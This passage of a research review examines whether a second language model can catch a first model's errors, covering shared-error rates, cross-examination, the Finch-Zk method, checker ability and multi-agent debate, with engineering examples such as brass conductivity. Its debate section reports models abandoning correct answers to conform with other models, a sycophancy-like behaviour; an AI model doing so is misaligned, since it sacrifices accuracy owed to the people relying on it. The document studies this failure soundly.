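On Helm, which includes many commercial models, choosing the second model from a different company lowers *s* only from about 62% to 60% for models of average accuracy. In the correlated example, this would reduce the share of agreed answers that are wrong from 9.4% to 9.1%. Doing so might also reduce *c*, the chance that both models are wrong, but this regression doesn't measure that. Company and architecture matter more on HuggingFace, where many models are modified versions of the same few open ones.

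Models from different companies may still be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

The most accurate models can still be the better choice for an engineer, even though they share more errors. Suppose two better models are each wrong 10% of the time, with the same correlation between their errors as before, and *s* is 0.75 instead of 0.6. Then 4.6% of their agreed answers are wrong, about half the rate in the correlated example, because the improvement in accuracy outweighs the higher *s*.

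*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has results for small models that also suggest a checker's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from a different family than the generator. The paper measures how well agreement with a checker separated right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice exam questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen-7B was a better checker than Llama-3-8B for generators from both families. It scored 0.82 against 0.75 when the generator was Llama-1B, and 0.84 against 0.78 when the generator was Qwen-0.5B. Qwen-7B was about 10 points more accurate than Llama-3-8B, which probably explains both results.

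Accuracy and shared errors both matter when adding more models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent, but gives an example where they weren't. On a question about transport in nerve cells, a group with an average accuracy of 81% failed because nearly all its members were GPT models that made the same error, while a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% got it right. This is a single question, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

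Other evidence suggests that models of similar ability answer more alike than models from the same developer. On the Colombian law questions, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, the most accurate models tended to get many of the same questions right and wrong, which limits how many errors a vote among them can correct.

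Some pairs of models share fewer errors than others, and Tieman and Markou tried to identify them from how the models write. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Then they measured how much better a compression program could shorten one model's text after processing another's. If two models write in similar patterns, one model's text helps to compress the other's. Tieman and Markou also corrected for how often each character appeared.

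Pairs of models with less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, the overlap averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models with dissimilar patterns might therefore remove about half of the excess overlap. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way makes the models' combined answers more accurate.

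A blog post, *Dealing with Hallucinations*, gives a more optimistic account. It describes a test of 11 models on sorting customer messages into categories such as billing and refunds. Sending every disagreement between two models to a person cut errors from 14.1% to 3.7%, and people reviewed only 12.6% of the messages. The post attributes this to mistakes that are "mostly independent", but its figures don't fit that. If a model is wrong 14.1% of the time, a second model with independent errors should disagree with it on at least 14.1% of messages. The errors can't have been independent, unless the figures come from different sets of models. The check still removed most of the errors, so disagreement can be useful even without independence.

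### Do these results apply to engineering numbers?

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice questions, where two models that are both wrong have only a few options to choose from. When an engineer asks for a conductivity or a service life, the answer can be any number, so wrong answers can scatter over many values. If they do, *s* is close to zero, the models disagree in nearly every case where both are wrong, and a match is strong evidence that the number is right.

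The two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used suggest that more options reduce *s*, though less than chance would predict. Going from three wrong options to nine would cut *s* from 33% to 13% if models chose at random, but the measured rate fell only from 60% to 42%. The leaderboards covered different models and questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Wrong answers to math problems often differ from one another. Ding tested GPT-4.1 on competition problems with answers from 0 to 999 and found that its errors often did not settle on a single wrong value. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that harder multiplication problems produced more varied answers. When the researchers required more of the 50 voters to agree before accepting an answer, their measure of trust in the accepted answers rose from 0.61 to 0.88.

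According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the right answer can be the most common even when a model gives it less than half the time, if the wrong answers are spread over many values and so split the vote. However, the paper found that models often concentrate on one wrong answer. Its results are for repeated answers from one model, but the same reasoning applies to two different models.

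A slip in a long multiplication can produce almost any number, but a model that doesn't know a material property is likely to fall back on a typical textbook value. If two such models each independently give the same textbook figure 70% of the time, they will give the same wrong value at least 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which is well within the multiple-choice range. For Waterline's electrodes, the textbook figure might have been a lifetime from capacitor research. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which tested 25 models on four materials science tasks, describes precise, consistent but wrong numerical predictions as an unsolved problem.

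Shared sources have a similar effect. Two models that learned a misprint from the same handbook will both repeat it, and two models with web search may find the same page. If both cite the same paper, the engineer has only one piece of evidence.

The tolerance for counting two numbers as equal also changes *s*. Suppose wrong values fall at random within a range, evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the top of the range is *F* times the bottom, and two values count as equal when the larger exceeds the smaller by no more than a fraction *t*, then

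*s* = 2*x* − *x*², where *x* = ln(1 + *t*) / ln *F*.

The table applies this to the correlated pair, for which *r* is 0.72 and *c* is 0.12.

| Range of the wrong values | Tolerance | *s* | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5% | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| Tenfold | 25% | 0.18 | 3.0% |
| Twofold | 5% | 0.14 | 2.2% |
| Twofold | 25% | 0.54 | 8.3% |

A 25% tolerance on a property whose plausible values span only a factor of two brings the result close to the 9.1% in the multiple-choice-like example, even when the models share no source or textbook figure. A wide tolerance also lets a right value match a wrong one, a case the formula leaves out. If one model gives 120 W/m·K for cartridge brass and another gives 145, a 25% tolerance counts them as agreeing, although a design that needs the value to within 5% can't use the second.

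Disagreement also has more than one cause. In *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), Gemini and Claude extracted data from the same 30 materials papers. Their average similarity score was 89% for values stated directly in the text. But from the same figure, one model read a spall strength (the tension at which a shocked material breaks apart) as 0.45 gigapascals and the other read it as 0.55. In another paper, they took different values from one table because they interpreted the onset of yielding differently. In a case like that, neither number is necessarily fabricated, and the engineer can see from the disagreement that the question needs a clearer definition.

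No study appears to have measured how often different models, working from memory, give the same wrong value for a material property or process parameter. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of numbers. Tieman and Markou's ten benchmarks included two sets of mathematics problems with numerical answers, but these depend more on calculation than recall. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for numerical estimates, but on only eight tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when models make rough estimates of unknown quantities, the errors they share on individual questions limit the benefit of combining them.

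*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has the clearest figures for answers that can take any value within a range. It compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By a standard formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, would be worth 1.9 to 2.5.

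Part of this overlap probably arises because the outcomes being forecast depend partly on chance. If two good forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error, though neither made a mistake. The conductivity of an alloy at a stated temperature doesn't depend on chance in this way, so the correlation could be lower for engineering values. It could also be higher for a property with one widely repeated wrong figure.

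Measuring *s* for a particular field would take many test questions, because only questions that both models get wrong provide information about it. In the correlated example, both models would get about 12 out of 100 questions wrong. If their wrong answers matched on 7 of those 12, the 95% confidence interval for *s* would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

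## Does a second model catch the first model's errors?

A model that checks an answer without debating it with the model that wrote it can catch an error either because it learned the correct value in training or because the answer is internally inconsistent. Catching errors through inconsistencies has proved much easier than catching them through knowledge of the correct value.

### Cross-examination

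In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) based their method on courtroom cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions a witness to expose contradictions. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. Another, the examiner, asks questions about it and follows up on the replies for up to five rounds, then declares the claim correct or incorrect. In 9% to 15% of examinations the examiner did neither, and the researchers counted the claim as rejected.

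In two of the three set-ups, the same model made the claims and examined them. In the third, ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 1,000 questions from each of four sets of general-knowledge facts. ChatGPT examined each claim three times, and the majority verdict caught 74% to 77% of the wrong claims. Asking LLaMA whether it was sure caught 14% to 38%. Of the claims ChatGPT rejected, 80% to 88% were wrong.

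ChatGPT's precision in catching errors was high partly because LLaMA was wrong so often. On the set where LLaMA got three-quarters of the questions wrong, the published figures imply that ChatGPT also rejected about 31% of LLaMA's correct claims.

Cross-examination mainly exposes guesses, because a model that guessed is likely to change its answer when questioned in a different way. It fails when the wrong answers are consistent with each other. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false replies. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked how many vertices an octahedron has, it repeated eight and added that three edges meet at each, which describes a cube but agrees with the claim.

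A later method gives the second model an even smaller task. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* describes how researchers ask one model the same question several times and have a second model group the answers by meaning. Many groups suggest that the first model is guessing. The second model never judges whether an answer is true, so this method, like any repeated questioning, can miss an error that the first model repeats.

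### Why is an invented artist easier to catch than a wrong conductivity?

Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024), in *Good Parenting is all you need*, asked seven models to write a blog post about "the Danish artist Flipfloppidy", who doesn't exist. Most of the models invented a career for him. Each model then reviewed posts by all seven, including its own, and the writer revised its post after receiving the review. The researchers ran each of the 49 pairings of writer and reviewer 100 times, for a total of 4,900 runs.

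The larger models did very well. Llama3-70b identified the fabrication in 98% of cases and corrected its own text after criticism in 86%. The rates for Mixtral-8x7b were 55% and 46%, and Gemma-7b found nothing in several pairings. What counted as a correction varied. GPT-4o, reviewing itself, replaced the invented artist, Flipfloppidy, with a real one, Asger Jorn. GPT-4 Turbo kept Flipfloppidy and relabelled the post as fiction. The paper counts this as a success, although it presents a very similar revision by Gemma-7b as a failure.

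All 4,900 runs used the same invented artist, so a reviewer that objected to every text would have scored close to 100%. The runs don't measure how often these reviewers would have rejected a post about a real but obscure painter.

The test was also easy in a way that matters for engineering, because the reviewer only had to notice that it did not recognize the name. The whole career was invented, so almost any objection was right. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had models write false claims on purpose, such as one placing the town of Fontenay in Antarctica. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these claims, a higher share than it caught of the models' ordinary mistakes.

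A figure of 135 W/m·K for cartridge brass, which should be about 120, gives the checking model much less evidence of an error. The alloy is real, the unit is right, and many other brasses have similar conductivities. To detect the error, the checker needs a reference value that is off by less than the generator's 15 W/m·K.

Suppose a checker's remembered values scatter around the true ones with a standard deviation of 10%, and it flags any figure that differs from its own by more than a set amount. Assuming a normal distribution, it would flag these shares of the generator's figures:

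| Error in the generator's figure | Flags differences above 10% | Flags differences above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 32% | 5% |
| 10% | 52% | 16% |
| 30% | 98% | 84% |
| 100% (twice the true value) | nearly all | nearly all |

This checker is excellent at catching figures that are twice the true value. No setting works well for 10% errors, because a limit tight enough to catch half of them also flags a third of the correct figures. An experiment with invented people provides some evidence about the bottom row of this table, but none about the second row.

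### How does Finch-Zk compare an answer with other models' answers?

A more elaborate method from 2025 looks for errors of ordinary size by comparing an answer, sentence by sentence, with what other models write. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, call it Finch-Zk. "Zero-knowledge" here means that the system consults no database or search engine. It works in five steps:

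1. It prepares seven versions of the question. One is the original, and the others rephrase it, break it into parts, add context or ask for a longer or step-by-step answer.
2. It collects ten answers to these versions from four models (two Claude models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1).
3. It splits the generator's answer into sentences.
4. A judge model, by default the small Claude 3 Haiku, compares each sentence with each of the ten answers and marks it as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
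5. By default, the model that wrote the original answer also corrects it. It rewrites the doubtful sentences, using the contradictions as evidence, then reads the other models' answers and produces a final version of the whole text.

The scoring in step 4 is biased towards flagging sentences. An answer that supports the sentence counts as 0, one that contradicts it counts as 1, and one that does neither counts as 0.5. The system then takes a weighted average in which a contradiction has twice the weight of support and four times the weight of a neutral answer. If *n* of the ten answers contradict a sentence and the rest support it, the score is 4*n* / (20 + 2*n*). The system sends any sentence scoring above 0.33 for rewriting, so two contradictions are just enough (0.333). It labels the sentence a contradiction only if there are at least six.

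When none of the ten answers mentions the matter, the score is 0.5, and Finch-Zk also sends the sentence for rewriting. This is a problem for engineering data because a correct value that only one research group has measured will often be missing from the other models' answers, and Finch-Zk would then treat it as doubtful.

The researchers tested detection on FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT answers in which people marked the errors sentence by sentence. They compared Finch-Zk with GPT-4 judging the answers, with and without retrieved source documents, and with SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT is an older method that compares an answer with repeated answers from a single model. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

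| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 24% | 3% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with retrieved sources | 39% | 5% | 63% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 54% | 17% | 41% |
| Finch-Zk | 53% | 14% | 46% |
| Finch-Zk, all samples from one model | 55% | 16% | 43% |

Finch-Zk caught about half the wrong sentences, and more than half the sentences it flagged were correct. The paper's headline improvement of up to 39% is a relative gain in F1 score, which combines recall and precision, over GPT-4 alone. The gain over SelfCheckGPT was about 5%. The answers in FELM came from an early version of ChatGPT, but the sampled models date from 2025, so the checkers had an advantage that an engineer checking a current model wouldn't have.

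The last row isolates the effect of using different models, which was small for single sentences. The choice of judge mattered more. In a cheaper version, where the judge reads all the sentences at once, Claude 3 Haiku caught 72% of the wrong sentences and the much stronger Claude 4 Sonnet caught 87%, both with a false-alarm rate of about 26%.

Using different models seemed to help with correction. On the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, Claude 4 Sonnet answered 71.7% correctly on its own and 75.8% with Finch-Zk. When all ten samples came from Claude, the score fell back to 71.7%. But the gain with Finch-Zk was only eight questions, and picking the best-supported of ten answers from Claude alone gained four. Llama 4 Maverick gained 17 questions with Finch-Zk, going from 68.2% to 76.8%.

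With Claude's extended thinking switched on, Finch-Zk raised the score from 72.2% to 80.3%, so a model that already reasons at length can still benefit.

Correcting and checking one Claude answer this way cost about 39 cents instead of one cent and took 38 seconds instead of 11. The paper suggests using three samples with the cheaper judging to save money, and says this maintains accuracy. However, its own test with three samples scored 69.7%, lower than Claude without any checking.

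The researchers also had models grade the full responses. Of the corrected Llama answers, only 76.8% chose the right option, but a judge model with access to reference explanations rated 90.9% as accurate. Unless the automatic marking missed some right options, the judge approved at least 28 responses that reached the wrong answer.

In a separate test on 50 everyday questions, people preferred the corrected version 42 times. The corrected versions were about 50% longer, so some of that preference may have been for the added detail. A rewrite can fix one fact and add several new ones that also need checking.

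### Do better models make better checkers?

The large effect of the judge in Finch-Zk suggests that a checker's own ability matters. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by using 15 models both as generators and as checkers. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. The checkers had no reference answers and, where possible, received equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

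Overall, models that solved more problems themselves were also better at checking. The relationship was nearly linear for problems of medium difficulty but much weaker for hard ones. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers passed levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard problems in the other two subjects, greater ability barely helped.

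Problem difficulty mostly affected false alarms and had no consistent effect on recall. A checker often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the generator's, so on a hard problem it may reject a right answer because its own is wrong. Checkers made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

Recall did depend on the generator. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so their similarity may have contributed, but nearly every checker caught a smaller share of errors as generators improved. Weak models contradict themselves and make obvious mistakes. When a strong model misses a case early on, it tends to carry the mistake through consistently, so the solution looks sound.

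Suppose a generator gets 100 of 1,000 numbers wrong, and a checker with a recall of 17% flags 17 of them, along with 5% of the right ones. Then 83 wrong numbers and 855 right ones pass, so 8.8% of the accepted numbers are wrong, compared with 10% without a check. With a recall of 68%, 3.6% would be wrong.

An engineer using the best available generator has fewer errors to find, but those that remain are the hardest for any checker to detect. A better checker may not fix this. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B when both checked the strongest generators, because neither helped much. These are all older models, so the results can't tell us current detection rates. But the decline in checkers' usefulness with stronger generators persisted when the researchers tried reasoning models and a larger open model, and there is no obvious reason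 for newer models to have reversed it.

### Should the checker come from a different family?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured each pairing by its "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 80% of all answers are right and 90% of accepted answers are right, the gain is 10 percentage points.

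Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, somewhat more when the checker came from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. The models that were best at solving problems were the most likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. Reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems at length, made them more likely to accept these wrong answers but better at checking answers from other families.

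This is partly because reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older model families. Asking a model to recheck an answer it has already checked adds little.

The other part seems to be a preference for familiar text. Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' written solutions were, the more often the checker accepted the generator's wrong answers. This held even between model families, so using a checker from another company doesn't guarantee that it works differently.

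It is less clear whether this is a real preference. A checker that would have made the same mistake will also accept it, whatever its style, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from a correlation.

Another problem with the comparison is that the researchers averaged over all the generators in each arrangement. A strong model checking itself has to detect a strong generator's errors, which Zhou and colleagues found the hardest to catch, whereas many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker. A strong generator also leaves less room for improvement, since a model that is right 95% of the time can't gain more than 5 points. Some of the advantage of cross-family checking probably comes from these differences in strength.

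Choosing a checker from a different model family is still reasonable and seldom has a drawback, but the case for choosing a capable checker is stronger. The Finch-Zk results also support this ranking for error detection. The case for having a strong reasoning model review its own work is the weakest.

### What can a checker notice without looking anything up?

Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and least with general knowledge and specialized science. A completed sudoku is hard to produce but easy to check, since the checker only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. But checking a recalled fact, such as the conductivity of an alloy, takes the same knowledge as stating it, and a checker that never learned the value can't recover it by reasoning longer.

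A checker with different training may have learned a value that the generator didn't, but this is least likely on the questions the generator gets wrong, because rare values are rare in both models' training data. In the correlated pair from the previous section, each model was wrong on 20% of questions and both were wrong on 12%. The checker was therefore right on 80% of all questions, but on only 40% of those the generator got wrong (8 in 20). If it accepts every figure it can't correct, it can catch at most 40% of the generator's errors. Comparing the two models' independent answers caught 64%, because two wrong values sometimes differ. That advantage may be lost if the checker has already read the generator's figure.

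Errors in the use of a number are a different matter. Suppose a generator calculates the heat flow through a brass plate 3 mm thick, with an area of 0.01 m² and a temperature difference of 5 K:

120 × 0.01 × 5 / 3 = 2 W.

The thickness should be in metres, so the last divisor is 0.003 and the answer is 2,000 W. A checker can find this error without knowing about brass, because the unit of conductivity contains a metre and the thickness is in millimetres. If the generator had instead converted the thickness correctly but used the wrong conductivity, 150 W/m·K, the result would still have been wrong, but the checker would have found no error in the calculation.

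A checker can also catch some contradictions with arithmetic alone. If an answer specifies 10,000 cycles of twenty minutes each but gives the length of the test as three weeks, the checker can calculate that the cycles would take nearly twenty weeks. It can't tell from this calculation whether 10,000 cycles was a sensible claim.

This kind of check could have caught even the octahedron error that got through cross-examination. Eight vertices with three edges at each make 12 edges, since every edge has two ends. An octahedron has eight faces. For any convex solid, vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2, but here the sum is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. A question whose answer contradicted the wrong vertex count could have exposed the error, even if the examiner model couldn't supply the correct count (six).

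General knowledge can also help a checker reject some wrong values when it has no data for the specific material. For example, a model trained without data on a particular brass may still reject a thermal conductivity of 450 W/m·K because it is higher than that of pure copper, and adding zinc to copper lowers its conductivity, but this reasoning gives no basis for rejecting 150 W/m·K.

### What do commercial products report?

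Several products now have one company's model review another's. GitHub, for example, offers a reviewer called Rubber Duck for its coding agent. When Claude writes the code, a GPT model critiques the plan and the result. In May, GitHub added the reverse, with Claude reviewing GPT's work (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of difficult programming problems. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the reviewed version scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub's announcement includes no comparison with Sonnet reviewing itself or with a second Claude model as reviewer, so the gain could come from having any review at all.

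The errors GitHub chose as examples can be found by reading the code. In one, a loop overwrote each result with the next, which dropped three of the four search categories. In another, a scheduler would have stopped immediately after starting, without running any jobs. If the same program had contained a fabricated material property, the reviewer would have had nothing comparable to trace.

Microsoft's Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, is closer to what an engineer might use for a literature search. Its Critique feature has Claude review a draft by GPT before the user sees it. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reports that Critique is on by default when the user lets the software choose the model, and that a second feature, Council, shows different models' responses side by side.

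*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's research agent on DRACO, a 100-task research benchmark covering accuracy, completeness and objectivity. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* presents the result as an advantage of multi-model systems over single-model ones.

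However, this compares two whole products, which differ in more than the review step. Microsoft ran its own system but took the competitor's score from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The combined score also doesn't show how much of the difference came from accuracy and how much from fuller reports.

Both companies are vendors reporting their own figures, and in a sense so are the developers of Finch-Zk, who work at Amazon Web Services, which sells access to several of the models involved. The study by Lu and colleagues comes from New York University, and Zhou and colleagues worked at Salesforce and two universities. Neither study tested a commercial review product, but both include separate counts of the errors the checker caught and the correct answers it rejected, which the product announcements lack.

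## Does debate work better than asking one model several times?

A review ends with the checker's verdict, but in multi-agent debate every model reads the others' answers and can revise its own. Debate takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and in most controlled tests it has done no better than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer.

### How a debate runs

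The best-known procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It has no judge and no assigned sides. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran it with three agents, each of which is a language model or a separate copy of one:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
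2. Each agent then receives the other two answers, with their reasoning. The prompt asks it to use them "as additional advice", to examine its own solution and theirs, and to give an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 with the updated answers.
4. The software takes a majority vote over the final answers.

Du and colleagues reported that debate beat a single model on six tasks that tested reasoning and factual accuracy. The single model either answered once, step by step, or reviewed its own answer. Debated answers were also less likely to contain false facts that the models were unsure of. These results are dated because developers have long since replaced the models. Later researchers have mostly questioned the comparison with a single model.

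### What is a fair comparison?

Three agents that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers. If the nine together beat a single answer, the improvement may come from the discussion or just from making more attempts. A fair test gives the single model the same amount of computation, for example by asking it nine times and taking a vote. Even this comparison slightly favours debate, because the debating agents use extra computation to read one another's answers.

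*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test by Huang and colleagues (2024), in which debate did not beat repeated sampling on grade-school mathematics problems when both methods used the same number of answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects more directly in *Debate or Vote*. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers, given before any agent had seen another's, with a vote after debate. The agents were five copies of one small model, tested on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy when every agent read all the others' answers.

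| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With Llama, voting on the first answers scored 10.4 points higher than one agent, but two rounds of discussion then lowered the score by 3.1 points. The vote also needed only five answers instead of fifteen. In Choi and colleagues' averages, Qwen did worse after three or five rounds of debate than a single agent did, although they write that debate consistently outperforms a single agent.

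Much of Qwen's loss came from one benchmark, arithmetic. The vote got 99% of those problems right and a single agent 81%, but two rounds of debate got only 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the vote and the two-round debate both scored about 73%, and debate did better on some of them, such as commonsense questions (86% to 83%). Without the arithmetic, Llama's vote was still about 2.5 points ahead of its two-round debate. Debate therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it did the most damage on arithmetic, which resembles an engineering calculation.

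### Why might discussion add nothing?

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the total. When the agent reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds one to the matching tally for each.

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose five agents each start with a tally of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of their five answers will be right, and adding these to each tally makes it six to four, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, each agent's chance might rise to 70% because four of the answers are right, or fall to 50% because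 only two are.

A majority vote among independent agents is more accurate than a single agent if each agent is more likely to be right than wrong. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the same agents debate for one round before voting, the majority is right about 67% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but their answers are no longer independent because they all depend on the same five first answers.

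The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. If agents can recognize sound arguments, right answers will gain more support than wrong ones, and debate will help. Choi and colleagues got better results from debate when they changed the procedure to give correct answers more weight. The value of debate therefore depends on whether the models can tell good arguments from bad ones, and on whether there is anything to argue about in the question.

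Suppose three agents calculate the heat flow through the brass plate from the previous section, and one of them leaves the thickness in millimetres. The others' working includes the missing conversion, so the agent can use it to correct its mistake. Now suppose one agent gives the correct conductivity for the brass, 120 W/m·K, and the other two give 135. None of them can derive the value, so they have no reasoning to compare, only the two-to-one split in their answers.

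### Why do models give up right answers?

Conformity is a model's tendency to adopt the answer that most of the other models give. It does harm when the model switches from a right answer to the majority's wrong one. It resembles sycophancy, except that the model agrees with other models instead of a user.

Some conformity is reasonable. If three equally reliable colleagues work independently and two get the same number, the third should probably reconsider. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority among them is weaker evidence than a majority among independent colleagues.

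Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 commonsense questions, 100 exam questions on general subjects and 100 grade-school mathematics problems, and each test was repeated five times. The researchers compared the vote after debate with the vote over first answers. Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. Many of the changes were within the run-to-run variation. The largest change was a fall from 40% to 28% on exam questions, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents.

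Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff. This did not reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases it increased them.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used larger groups and a stricter control. Ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate version, each copy read the other nine copies' reasoning before revising. In the control, each copy saw only its own previous answer. Both versions ended with a vote. The questions included arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers and exam questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

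| | One answer | Debate | Separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

In the first row, debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic compared with one answer, but revising separately did slightly better. Separate revision did better than debate in all six rows, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because every agent had to read nine explanations in each round.

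A third version gave the agents explanations of unrelated problems and beat debate in five of the six cases. The relevant explanations were therefore, if anything, less useful than the unrelated ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated explanations were coherent and may have contained useful arithmetic steps.

The causes differed between models. On arithmetic, a Ministral agent with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' explanations. Agreement within the group also fell, so the extra text seems to have confused these agents rather than drawn them to a consensus. Debate made Qwen's agents agree more, with 90% giving the most common answer on the exam questions, compared with 82% after separate revision, but the debated answers were right less often. An engineer should trust nine-out-of-ten agreement less after a debate than among answers given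 separately.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also argue that the groups discarded correct answers they had already found. After debate on the exam questions, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer 81% of the time, but the group chose it only 62% of the time. This gap probably overstates the loss, because the questions had four options and ten agents guessing at random would include the right answer about 94% of the time.

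All the models in these experiments were small, and most are now old. Newer models may be less easily persuaded to change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much disagreement the models expressed, but their final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no right answer, so the study did not measure accuracy.

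### When does debate help?

The largest gains come from logic puzzles, where a model can check an argument by following it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which some players always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. The agents had to work out every player's role from the players' statements. They proposed a full solution, then discussed the players one at a time and revised their answers after each discussion.

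A group's answer to a four-player puzzle was completely right 17% of the time before debate and 69% afterwards. With eight players, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. These gains are far larger than those in the other studies, and the puzzles resemble an engineering derivation more than trivia questions do.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the exchange of arguments. Wu and colleagues mainly compared the results with the agents' first proposals, and did not give a single model the same amount of computation to work through the players one by one. The group's starting point was also unusually low. On four-player puzzles, its first solution was right half as often as an average agent's, which was right 35% of the time. The group voted on each player separately, so it could combine roles from different solutions into one that was wrong as a whole. A supervisor model, such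 as GPT-5, broke ties, which may also have helped.

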